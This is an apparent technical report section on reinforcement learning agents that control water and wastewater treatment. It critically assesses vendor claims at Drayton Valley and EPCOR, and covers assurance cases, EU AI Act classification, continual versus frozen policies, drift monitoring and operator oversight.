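A chemical saving is worth little if the water gets worse, and a finding of "no significant difference" in quality doesn't show that it stayed acceptable. Suppose the largest acceptable increase in average filtered turbidity is 0.02 NTU. A short trial finds an increase of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.02. The difference isn't significant, but the true increase could be as high as 0.05. A longer trial with the same average increase and a standard error of 0.004 gives an upper limit of about 0.018, which supports the claim that quality held up. Averages can still hide brief peaks, so the report should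 also list every time turbidity crossed the limit.

Savings in one part of the plant can also raise costs in another. Using less coagulant may lead to more frequent backwashes or more chlorine use downstream. Reports of drinking-water trials therefore need to include organic matter, chlorine use, backwash water and sludge as well as coagulant use.

### Drayton Valley

Few reinforcement learning agents have controlled a working drinking-water plant, and the one at Drayton Valley has received the most attention. The work began at a pilot plant that is separate from the town's supply. According to an October 2023 update to *ISL Adapt* (2021), from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), university researchers were still working at the pilot plant while a separate Amii team worked with data from the main plant. The Amii team had built a simulator and concluded that cleaning the membranes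 more selectively could save energy without shortening the membranes' lifespan.

By June 2025 an agent from RL Core, a company that grew out of this research community, was adjusting treatment of the town's own water supply. *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that the software continually changed the chemical dose and how often the filters were washed. Operators set the permitted ranges, and the software ran on servers at the site. This press report independently confirms that the agent was in use, but Hemmadi didn't measure its results.

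RL Core describes its 13% figure as a saving in chemical use in one place and in chemical cost in another. These are the same only if the chemical product and its price didn't change. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations* repeats the 13% and adds a 15% reduction in the water wasted during backwashing, but says only that the results indicate these gains "are possible". It gives no method of its own, so its 13% probably comes from the same data and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

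A saving of 13% is fairly easy to distinguish from noise. With the 20% daily variation used above, it takes about 37 independent days with each controller, or about 150 in each of two long blocks if the correlation is 0.6, so a year of operation would be enough. Bias is the larger risk, because the river changes so much through the year that the choice of months could produce a difference of this size. The company's chart compares the agent with operator dosing in 2025, but neither RL Core's page nor the association's article explains how days were assigned to each, or gives turbidity, organic carbon or chlorine figures for the treated water. Without those figures, a reader can't tell whether the agent cut wasteful dosing or reduced a safety margin.

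The company reported a 95% cut in response time, but the correct figure is 92%. In a later press release, the company, which now writes its name as RLCore, described the cut as a "95% increase in response time", which would literally mean that the plant responds more slowly. A faster response also doesn't show that the responses were right.

RL Core's *Drayton Valley Backwash Agent* describes a comparison with a second membrane train, which is the stronger design. The comparison uses permeability, the flow through each square metre of membrane per unit of pressure. The agent's train began 11 litres per square metre per hour per bar below the baseline train and ended 32 above it ten months later, a relative change of 43 units. The company calls this a 25% increase. That would mean a starting point of about 170 if the percentage refers to the whole change, or about 130 if it refers only to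 the final gap.

The baseline is a problem because an agent from ISL, the engineering firm behind the pilot, was active on the baseline train until September 2025, according to the chart's caption. For much of the year, the chart therefore compares two agents and can't show how either would have done against the plant's normal schedule. If ISL's agent was cleaning less often to save energy, the baseline train may have fouled faster and made RL Core's agent look better. If it was cleaning well, the comparison understates RL Core's gain. Separate results for the months after September would help, as long as the analysis allowed for the condition in which ISL's agent left the membranes.

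Higher permeability also doesn't necessarily mean a longer membrane life, since aggressive cleaning can raise permeability while wearing the membrane out. RL Core says replacement costs $3 million about every ten years and estimates that one extra year would save the town $300,000. The company says only that the gain in permeability "may" extend the membrane's life, and ten months of data isn't enough to show that it does.

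### Scrubbers at EPCOR

EPCOR, the utility that treats Edmonton's wastewater, uses an RL Core agent to control odour. Scrubbers wash hydrogen sulphide out of the plant's air with a chemical solution. The agent adjusts the solution's pH, its oxidation-reduction potential (a measure of how strongly it oxidises) and the water flow. Odour control is a sensible place for an early deployment because the incoming load varies widely and the agent does not directly control the treated water.

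RL Core's home page claims a 47% reduction in scrubber chemical at EPCOR in less than 12 months. RL Core's *How Smart Process Automation Cut Wastewater Chemical Costs By $75,000 Annually* reports that an unnamed major wastewater facility cut spending by about 25%. Water Equipment Registry's *RLCore*, a commercial directory entry, attributes that case to EPCOR's Gold Bar plant and says the $75,000 is for each scrubber. If so, spending on one scrubber was about $300,000 a year, and a 47% cut would have saved about $141,000.

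Both percentages could be true. If one of two chemicals made up 53% of the bill and its use fell by 47% while the other stayed the same, total spending would fall by 25%. The figures might also come from different scrubbers or different months. But a reader who sees only the 47% will expect a financial saving nearly twice the one in the case study.

The directory also lists a rise in the median removal rate from about 81% to 90.2%. That would be a substantial environmental gain, because the share of hydrogen sulphide escaping the scrubber would fall by roughly half, from about 19% to 9.8%. The controller could plausibly have achieved this with less chemical if the old fixed doses were too high at quiet times and too low at busy ones. But other changes at the plant could have had the same effect. EPCOR's *2024 Annual Wastewater System Report* (2025) records that the utility commissioned two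 new scrubbers in 2024 and upgraded another. If the new units took over part of the load, the older ones would have needed less chemical regardless of how they were controlled.

Comparing a baseline from early autumn with an agent period from midwinter would also give a false saving, because hydrogen sulphide levels vary with the season. Outdoor hydrogen sulphide exceeded Alberta's air-quality objectives several times in 2024, mostly in September and October, when the weather was still warm and there was little rain to flush the sewers. EPCOR's *2025 Annual Wastewater System Report* (2026) records the same pattern in August and September 2025. These readings don't show that the agent failed, since an outdoor monitor picks up gas from every source nearby.

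EPCOR's operating approval requires it to report its scrubbers' chemical use to the province each year, so an outside analyst could check the savings. The analyst could divide each scrubber's monthly chemical use by the hydrogen sulphide it removed, then compare the agent-controlled scrubber with the others before and after the agent took over.

RL Core's home page also credits EPCOR with a 14.6% reduction in backwashing. This figure may come from the Drayton Valley plant, because the sentence mentions ultrafiltration and scrubber efficiency together and the figure is close to the 15% that Alberta Municipalities reports for that plant. But Gold Bar has membranes, so the attribution is uncertain.

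The company's overall figures are just as hard to trace. Its June 2026 press release claims improvements of 15 to 25% in chemical and energy consumption from live deployments, a range that includes neither the 13% nor the 47%. Amii's *From Research to Reality* gives 10 to 20% for "efficiency" at three plants in Alberta and British Columbia. Two of RL Core's founders are Amii fellows. Managers at both utilities praise the system in the company's publicity. Their statements contain no measurements, but they are good evidence that operators find the system useful, which affects whether a plant keeps using it.

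### Aeration, forecast and measured

RL Core's aeration figure, unlike the others, is a forecast. In mid-2026 the company's chief executive told WaterWorld that its simulation predicted a saving of 15 to 20% for a new customer with a power bill of about $250,000 a month. He expected data within two months and said the company would be happy with 5%. If the percentages apply to the whole bill, the forecast saving is about $37,500 to $50,000 a month, and a 5% saving would be about $12,500.

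Two months of data might not distinguish these outcomes. With 60 independent days split evenly between the controllers and 20% daily variation, a trial reaches 80% power only for savings of about 14.5% or more. It could confirm the forecast but would probably miss a real saving of 5%. The sample-size calculation also can't correct for a weak baseline, such as blowers that ran at a fixed speed before the trial.

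*Real-scale demonstration of digital twins-based aeration control policy optimization* (Heo, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes full-scale aeration control at a South Korean plant, using a method related to reinforcement learning. The plant removes nitrogen in two steps. One group of bacteria uses oxygen to turn part of the ammonium into nitrite. Anammox bacteria then combine the nitrite with the remaining ammonium to make nitrogen gas. This process needs less air than ordinary nitrification, but the second step works properly only if the first supplies the right mixture. The controller therefore adjusts the air to hold the ratio of nitrite to ammonium at 1.1.

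Heo and colleagues built a mathematical model of the plant from online sensor data and reported an accuracy above 95%. Their controller uses policy iteration, which alternates between two calculations. The first works out the long-term value $V_k$ of each plant condition under the current aeration rule $\pi_k$. The second improves the rule by choosing the best action in each condition:

$$\pi_{k+1}(s) = \arg\max_a \left[r(s,a) + \gamma V_k(f(s,a))\right]$$

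Here $f$ is the model's prediction of the next condition. This is the textbook formula, and it shows why Heo and colleagues call their method "inspired" by reinforcement learning. The program plans with a known model, so it doesn't need to try bad setpoints on the plant.

The paper reports using 16.7% less electricity while treating about 400 cubic metres of nitrogen-rich wastewater a day, and saving $19,724 a year. If the whole saving is on electricity, the original bill was about $118,000 a year. This is one of the more useful physical results, because it covers a full-scale biological process and names the quantity the controller had to keep on target. But the paper describes the result as "based on" the digital twin, which leaves some doubt about how much of the saving was metered and how much was modelled. The flow is also only about 2% of that in BSM1, and the process is more specialised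 than ordinary activated sludge.

### Laboratory rigs

Laboratory equipment lets researchers test a learning agent on real pumps or real microbes without risking anyone's water. At Aalborg University, Ledesma, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2020) developed an agent that learns online to control the level in an elevated reservoir (*Optimal Control for Water Distribution Networks with Unknown Dynamics*). They did so because small utilities often can't afford the detailed network model that MPC requires.

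The method assumes that the network behaves almost linearly near its normal operating point and that the cost grows with the square of each error. The action-value function then has a simple form:

$$Q(x,u) = \begin{bmatrix} x \\ u \end{bmatrix}^{T} H \begin{bmatrix} x \\ u \end{bmatrix}$$

where $x$ holds the measurements, $u$ is the pump command and $H$ is a table of numbers that the agent learns. With three measurements and one pump, $H$ has only ten different entries, compared with thousands of weights in a neural network. The agent can therefore learn from much less data. Ledesma and colleagues also add the accumulated level error to the measurements, as Zhang and colleagues did for their simulated tanks.

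Experiments on a small rig with a tank and a pump are meaningful evidence that the design is practical, since the physics on the rig and in a town are similar. A utility can't use them to budget for a saving, because a town's demand changes with holidays, leaks and fires, and a small rig can't reproduce all of these.

Biological treatment is harder to reproduce at small scale. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Reactor Integration for Intelligent Wastewater Treatment*, tested a reinforcement learning agent on a physical laboratory bioreactor and examined how it reached its decisions. This is an advance on BSM1, because living sludge can respond in ways that the benchmark's eight processes leave out. Researchers can also run several bench reactors side by side on the same feed, which makes for a better experiment than most plants can offer. However, a small vessel mixes far more evenly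 than a 1,333-cubic-metre tank, and experimenters control its inflow. An agent that succeeds in the laboratory may still fail at a full-scale plant, where it must handle storms, slow blowers and poorly maintained sensors.

Disinfection, the control loop where failure has the worst consequences, may get an externally funded full-scale trial. Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning* announced in August 2026 that the Water Research Foundation will test machine-learning control of chloramination, which disinfects with compounds of chlorine and ammonia, at a wastewater reclamation plant. The Los Angeles County Sanitation Districts are among the investigators. The announcement doesn't describe the controller as reinforcement learning, but the project's stated aims include compliance as well as cost. A trial that reports every low disinfectant residual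 alongside the chemical savings would give later trials of learning agents a standard to match.

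## Building the case for approval and keeping it valid

By the end of a live trial, a utility has simulation results, trip test records, operator logs and perhaps a measured saving. Someone then has to decide whether this evidence justifies leaving the agent in control. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision, so that a reader can check each step against its evidence. If a sensor or a chemical later changes, the utility can also use the case to see which parts of the argument depended on the old one.

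### An assurance case for a coagulant agent

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Whoever writes the case therefore has to name the application and the environment before making any claims.

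For example, an agent might adjust a coagulant dose once an hour (the numbers here are invented). The top claim might be that the agent can set the dose up to 10% above or below the operators' latest jar-test dose without making unsafe water more likely than under the operators alone. The claim applies only while the river's turbidity is below 40 NTU, the plant uses one named coagulant, the last jar test is less than 24 hours old, two turbidity analysers agree, and the software is running version 3 of the policy. Outside those conditions, the fallback controller sets the dose.

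| Subclaim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every dose in the band is safe | Hazard analysis; supervised tests of the lowest and highest dose | Nobody tested the lowest dose in cold, dirty water |
| The PLC keeps the dose in the band | Tests with out-of-range commands | The band moves with the agent's own dose |
| The agent chooses well within the band | Simulation, shadow mode and a closed-loop trial | The trial included no spring melt |
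| The readings are correct | Comparison of two analysers; weekly laboratory samples | Both analysers draw from the same fouled sample line |
| Independent protection stops bad water | Timed tests of the trip | The trip measures turbidity, but the problem is organic matter that uses up chlorine |
| People and the fallback can take over | Handover drills | The night shift has never done one |
| The argument stays true after approval | Version control and monitoring | A software update changes the policy but keeps the version number |

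The band is easy to get wrong. If the PLC measures the 10% from the current dose, ten hourly cuts of 10% leave $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of the jar-test dose, although every cut passes the check. To detect this error, the tester has to request the largest permitted cut for ten hours in a row, because a single out-of-range command would not reveal it.

The utility should ask somebody who would rather reject the agent to write the last column. The utility can answer a doubt by gathering new evidence or by narrowing the claim. For example, if the trial included no spring melt, it can exclude melt water from the operating conditions until the agent has run under supervision during a spring melt.

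Long arguments are also weaker than they look. If each of the seven subclaims has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all seven are true is about 70%. One false subclaim needn't lead to harm, because the trip may still work when the agent chooses badly. A second, independent way of stopping bad water strengthens the case, but adding an eighth subclaim that the top claim depends on weakens it.

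### AMLAS and its version for reinforcement learning

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, builds a safety argument in six stages that run alongside development. It suits systems that learn from labelled examples, such as image classifiers. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

1. **Scoping.** Engineers describe the system and its surroundings and decide which safety requirements the agent has to meet. This stage is the same in both versions.
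2. **Safety requirements.** A classifier's requirement can be an error rate, because each answer is right or wrong. A single dose usually isn't, so requirements for an agent mostly describe what happens over a sequence of actions.
3. **Data.** An agent generates its own data as it acts, so the team writes a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of assembling datasets. If the agent trains in a simulator, the simulator has to be accurate and cover the operating conditions.
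4. **Learning.** The developers train one or more agents, record the reward function and run the internal tests.
5. **Verification.** A separate team tests the chosen agent against its own plan, which the developers haven't seen.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers test the agent inside the whole system and log its errors. The log has to cover sequences of states, since the action that caused a failure may have come long before it.

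Every stage ends with a written argument and its evidence, and a failure sends the team back to an earlier stage.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. It has to reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time, averaged 15.9 steps in unsafe zones and hit the obstacle in 7.6% of missions. The verification team's 500 random trials gave similar results. The team then ran 250 more trials with the vehicle starting close to the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the agent failed. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the third stage.

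This is a good argument for hidden, targeted tests. For a dosing agent, the equivalent would be to start every run an hour before a storm. But the example also shows that a team can follow the stages and still accept weak evidence. With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate from about 57 to 63%, so it doesn't establish that the true rate is at least 60%. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the tests compare it with an average, and many missions can exceed 20 steps even when the average doesn't. The labels in the printed formulas for the mathematical check are also swapped, so as written the formulas require the vehicle to crash at least 60% of the time. The reported results suggest that the software checked the right property, but an assessor should always compare a formal property with the requirement it is meant to express.

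### Who has to accept the case

The utility is the first reader of the case because it remains responsible for the water, whoever supplied the agent. Its reviewers should include an operator and an engineer who had no part in the project. The insurer has a narrower interest and needs to know the worst credible loss, which protections are independent of the agent, and who is liable if the vendor changes the software remotely. Before the closed-loop stage, the utility should ask the insurer in writing whether its policy covers a loss that starts with an automated dose.

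Drinking-water regulators mostly judge the water and the treatment. EPA's national rules for surface water, which the states usually enforce, require a conventional filtration plant to keep its combined filtered water at or below 0.3 NTU in 95% of each month's readings and never above 1 NTU. The chlorine level in water entering the pipes may not stay below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours. Conventional plants generally must also remove 15 to 50% of the organic carbon in the raw water, depending on its quality. For an agent that sets the coagulant dose, the carbon rule may be the tightest, because a dose that leaves the water clear can still remove too little carbon. States also require certified operators, so a named person remains answerable for the plant.

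In England, the Drinking Water Inspectorate enforces regulations that put more weight on the company's own risk assessment. Each company must assess the hazards at every treatment works and keep turbidity below 1 NTU before disinfection. It must also keep disinfection by-products as low as it can without weakening disinfection, which again discourages cutting coagulant too far.

Neither country's drinking-water rules prescribe or forbid a particular control algorithm. A US utility would therefore need to show its state that the plant still meets the numerical limits and that any change to the approved treatment is acceptable. An English company would add the agent to its risk assessment as a new possible cause of each hazard. A wastewater plant's discharge permit similarly limits what leaves the site.

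Utilities can also use a free guide to AI in potable reuse, the treatment of wastewater to drinking standard, which Water Online's *Carollo Engineers And Partners Release Artificial Intelligence And Machine Learning Guidebook* announced in August 2026. The engineering firm Carollo wrote it with the National Water Research Institute, Baylor University and Yokogawa, with funding from the US Bureau of Reclamation. It covers deploying and maintaining AI tools, and its developers say many of the principles apply to ordinary water and wastewater plants. The guide is voluntary, so following it doesn't amount to approval, and its co-author Yokogawa sells learning controllers.

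### Whether EU law treats a dosing agent as high-risk

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including documentation, data quality and human oversight. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) explain how the Commission interprets that phrase.

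The European Commission counts the collection, treatment and disposal of wastewater as part of the supply of water, as long as this is an essential part of the operator's business. A factory that treats its own effluent would probably fall outside the rule. The rule also applies only to an operator that its national government has identified as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. A vendor may not know which of its customers have that status, but the Commission points out that a utility can require a compliant system in its purchasing terms without revealing its status.

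It is harder to decide whether an optimiser is a safety component. The draft excludes AI that only improves efficiency or cost and has no direct protective function. Under the draft, readers should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. On this reading, an agent that reduces coagulant use and is backed up by an independent trip is probably not high-risk.

The draft's examples make that less certain. A traffic-analysis platform is outside the category partly because it doesn't itself trigger changes on the road, while a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is inside it. An agent that writes setpoints resembles the second system. Having a person approve each dose wouldn't settle the question, because the Commission holds that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. The draft also uses the test of whether the AI protects the physical integrity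 of the infrastructure, which suits a bridge better than a treatment plant, because a plant can produce unsafe water without any physical damage. However, the draft lists AI that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water as a safety component, so the Commission evidently has contamination in mind too.

The law then changed when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026. It added three paragraphs to Article 6, two of which bear on this question. Under paragraph 1a, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation is not a safety component. Under paragraph 1b, however, such a system is a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

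A coagulant agent's position depends on that exception. Its purpose is to save money, but coagulation is also one of the plant's barriers against microbes, so a dose that is far too low could make people ill. The utility can reply that the PLC's limits and the trip would stop the harm, and that a failure that can't reach the public doesn't "endanger" anyone. The draft's advice to consider backups supports this reply, but the Commission wrote it before Parliament and the Council added paragraph 1b. I think the reply is reasonable for an agent limited to a narrow band with a tested, conventional trip, and weak for one with free control of the dose. A safety filter that itself uses machine learning is a clearer case, since its only purpose is protective. The Commission would also assess an agent and a learned filter together if they jointly determine the dose.

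The guidance on which AI systems count as high-risk is not yet settled. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. In mid-November 2026, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the classification guidance as a draft.

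The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, confirms that the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the date doesn't depend on whether technical standards are ready, so companies shouldn't count on another delay. Most of the standards aren't ready, but the first, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the Act's quality-management article.

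A system already in service before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It isn't clear how much retraining of a learning agent would count as a significant change. Separate terms apply to systems intended for public authorities, which could include a municipal utility.

### The case for an agent that keeps learning

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed agents should never stop learning. Their argument applies where the world is too complex for the agent to have found the best policy in training, and where the agent still receives a reward that reveals how well it is doing. They give four reasons why a frozen policy then falls behind, and all four apply to a treatment plant. The agent's own actions change its surroundings, as when its doses foul a membrane. The surroundings also change by themselves,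 with the seasons and with wear. The goals change when a permit or a chemical price changes. Eventually, the river also produces conditions that no training run included.

Their evidence comes from other industries and a small simulation. Cursor, which makes a code-completion tool, retrains its model on users' reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours. One such model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders learns as it runs and brings in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. In the simulation, of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a frozen policy failed as friction grew, while a continual learner kept working.

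The comparison with water treatment is weak for two reasons. Cursor's tool handles over 400 million requests a day, and an hourly dosing agent would need more than 45,000 years to make that many decisions. A bad dose can also reach a whole town, whereas a bad code suggestion wastes a moment of a programmer's time.

On safety, Behdin and colleagues argue that a frozen policy isn't a safe alternative, because it either degrades or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy. Their argument shows that leaving a frozen policy alone for years is unsafe, but not that an agent should change itself without anyone checking, particularly at a plant that already has operators and engineers who can check. They also limit their claim to rewards that can be trusted, and acknowledge that a failing sensor can corrupt the learning signal. A drifting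 turbidity analyser would corrupt it without the agent being able to detect the fault.

The question already arises in practice. According to WaterWorld, RLCore's RLTune starts from a year or two of a plant's records and then adapts continuously as new data arrives. Operators can take manual control at any time, and the agent doesn't learn directly from their actions while they have control. The company's executives don't explain in the article how they test an update before it affects a dose.

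### The case for frozen, numbered versions

A test result applies to the policy that was tested. If an agent updates itself after every hourly decision, it runs 2,160 policies during a 90-day trial, each for one hour. The trial then provides 90 days of evidence about the learning process but almost none about the policy that will run on day 91. Freezing the policy lets evidence about it accumulate. It also lets engineers replay an incident with the exact policy that caused it, and return to the previous version within minutes.

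Behdin and colleagues identify the weakness of freezing a model. In the Drayton Valley prediction tests, the frozen predictor fell behind while the one that kept learning caught up. The utility therefore needs a procedure for changing versions that is quick enough to keep up with changes in the plant and strict enough to keep the approval evidence valid.

One compromise is to bound the updates. The agent keeps learning, but software compares its proposed doses with those of the approved version on a fixed set of recorded situations $D$ and rejects any update that breaks

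$$\max_{s \in D}\ \lvert \pi_{new}(s) - \pi_{approved}(s)\rvert \le \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.3 mL/min, the new policy stays within 0.3 mL/min of the approved one in every recorded situation. The comparison has to be with the approved version, not yesterday's, because thirty small nightly updates could otherwise add up to a large change. The bound doesn't cover situations missing from $D$, such as a new kind of storm, where a learned policy is most likely to behave oddly.

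Alternatively, each candidate can run in shadow mode beside the approved version before it takes over. Two weeks of hourly decisions give 336 comparisons. If the candidate makes no unacceptable proposals, the 3/n rule puts its rate of such proposals below about 0.9%. This assumes that the decisions are independent, but those in neighbouring hours are not. Shadow mode also can't show how the candidate's own doses would have affected the water, and two uneventful weeks in August provide no evidence of how it would perform in November.

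A third approach is to approve the change procedure in advance. The utility and its regulator agree which parts of the agent may change, which tests each new version must pass, and who signs off on it. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts such plans for medical devices that use machine learning. Similarly, under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it in advance and documented it at the first assessment.

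| Approach | Speed of adaptation | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded updates | Hours to days | Situations missing from the comparison set |
| Shadow test of each candidate | Weeks | No evidence about the effect of new doses |
| Change procedure approved in advance | Depends on the tests | Developers can learn to pass the tests |

That last gap can be large. Suppose a bad policy has a 5% chance of passing the tests by luck. If the developers submit 20 such policies in turn, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The procedure should therefore limit the number of attempts and keep some tests hidden, as AMLAS-RL does.

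For a coagulant agent, the most defensible arrangement is a frozen policy with a pre-approved update procedure, in which every candidate goes through simulation, shadow mode and a short closed-loop trial in a narrow band. This procedure should change only the network's weights. A new reward, a new sensor input or a wider band changes the case for approval and should go back to the regulator. Continual learning is much easier to accept in a predictor that only informs operators. If the policy uses the predictor's output as an input, though, updating the predictor also changes the doses and needs the same checks.

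### When to test again

A change at the plant can invalidate evidence even if the policy stays the same. The utility should list the triggers in the assurance case, along with the subclaims each one affects. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Trigger | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement or recalibration of a sensor | The readings mean what they meant in training | Run old and new sensors side by side; retest data checks and the trip |
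| New coagulant, or a new strength | A given pump rate has the same effect | Jar tests, the worst-dose test and a new set of bounds |
| First spring melt or cold season for this version | The training and trial covered these conditions | Return to the narrow band, under supervision |
| Operators override 6% of decisions, up from 2% | The agent chooses well within its band | Review every override; replay those hours in simulation |
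| The safety filter changes 5% of proposals, up from 1% | The agent rarely demands protection | Find the cause; suspend the agent if nobody can |

Sensor replacement deserves particular attention because it looks harmless. Suppose the agent's penalty starts at 0.1 NTU and a new turbidity meter reads 0.02 NTU lower than the old one. Some water that used to read above the penalty threshold now reads below it, so a frozen policy will dose slightly less even though the river has not changed. If engineers retrain the agent on the new readings without correcting them, they build the error into the next version.

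A new chemical can change the effect of a given dosing action. If a supplier delivers coagulant at half the previous strength, 6 mL/min supplies only as much active coagulant as 3 mL/min did before. The PLC still enforces the same flow limits, but they no longer protect the water in the same way.

A falling override rate also needs investigating, because it may only mean that operators have stopped checking the controller's output. The same is true of a very high acceptance rate in the advice stage.

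### Detecting drift without constant false alarms

Some changes arrive without an event to trigger a test. A drift monitor looks for them by comparing what the plant does with what the approved model predicts. Each day it calculates the gap $z_t$ between the measured and predicted value, divided by the normal standard deviation of that gap. A single large gap may be noise, so the monitor accumulates them:

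$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which factories have used for decades, raises an alarm when the sum $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. A matching sum detects drift in the other direction. The allowance $k$, usually 0.5, keeps ordinary noise from accumulating. If filtered turbidity shifts upward by one standard deviation, the sum grows by about 0.5 a day and passes a threshold of 5 after roughly ten days.

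A lower threshold detects shifts sooner but causes more false alarms. With $h = 5$ and both directions monitored, standard tables give one false alarm every 465 days on average and 10.4 days to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Lowering $h$ to 4 cuts the detection time to 8.4 days, but false alarms then come every 168 days, nearly three times as often.

A plant that monitors 20 independent signals at the lower threshold will have a false alarm about every eight days, even though the rate for one signal sounds tolerable, and operators will soon dismiss the alarms. At the higher threshold it will have one about every 23 days. These figures assume that each day's gap is independent of the last. In a river it usually isn't, so false alarms come more often, and the utility should set the thresholds by running the monitor on a year of old records.

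Choosing fewer signals helps more than fine-tuning the threshold. Monitors on inputs, such as river turbidity and temperature, show when the agent is operating outside familiar conditions, while monitors on outcomes, such as filtered turbidity, organic carbon and membrane resistance after a backwash, show when something has gone wrong. An input alarm on its own could narrow the agent's band automatically without alerting anyone, but an outcome alarm should reach a person. Neither kind of monitor will detect a sensor error that affects the monitor's data as well as the agent's, so laboratory sampling has to continue.

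### What operators need to keep control

Operators need clear authority to switch the agent off without asking permission or justifying it first. If managers treat each override as lost savings, operators will hesitate when delay is most harmful. The utility should review overrides to learn about the agent, never to rank staff.

The display has to let an operator judge the agent in a few seconds. At a minimum it should show:

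- which controller is setting the dose now, and which policy version
- the jar-test dose, the agent's proposed dose and the dose the pump is delivering
- how close the dose is to each limit, and whether the filter has changed it
- the age and quality of every reading the agent uses
- the turbidity and organic carbon the agent's predictor expects in three hours
- what will happen to the dose if the operator switches to the fallback

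The forecast is worth the space because coagulant takes so long to act. If the predictor forecasts 0.06 NTU in three hours and the plant then measures 0.12 NTU, the operator has a reason to doubt the agent before turbidity reaches a limit.

Authority and a good display are of little use to an operator who has forgotten how to choose a dose. Aviation has studied this kind of skill loss for longer than most industries. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

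In a more recent example from medicine, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences between patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the fall.

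Neither study involved a treatment plant, but the aviation result fits dosing well. Operators may become worse at reading a jar test, noticing that an analyser has frozen, or remembering that last April's melt needed more coagulant than the turbidity indicated, but they are unlikely to forget how to type in a setpoint. Drills should therefore include working out what is wrong when a reading is misleading, as well as running the pump by hand.

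Operators also need frequent practice. An operator who used to choose a dose on 200 shifts a year would do so on only 12 with one manual shift a month. One manual day a week, chosen at random, would give the crew about 50 manual days a year, including some in bad weather. If the plant logs the doses and the water quality on those days, it can also keep comparing the operators with the agent.
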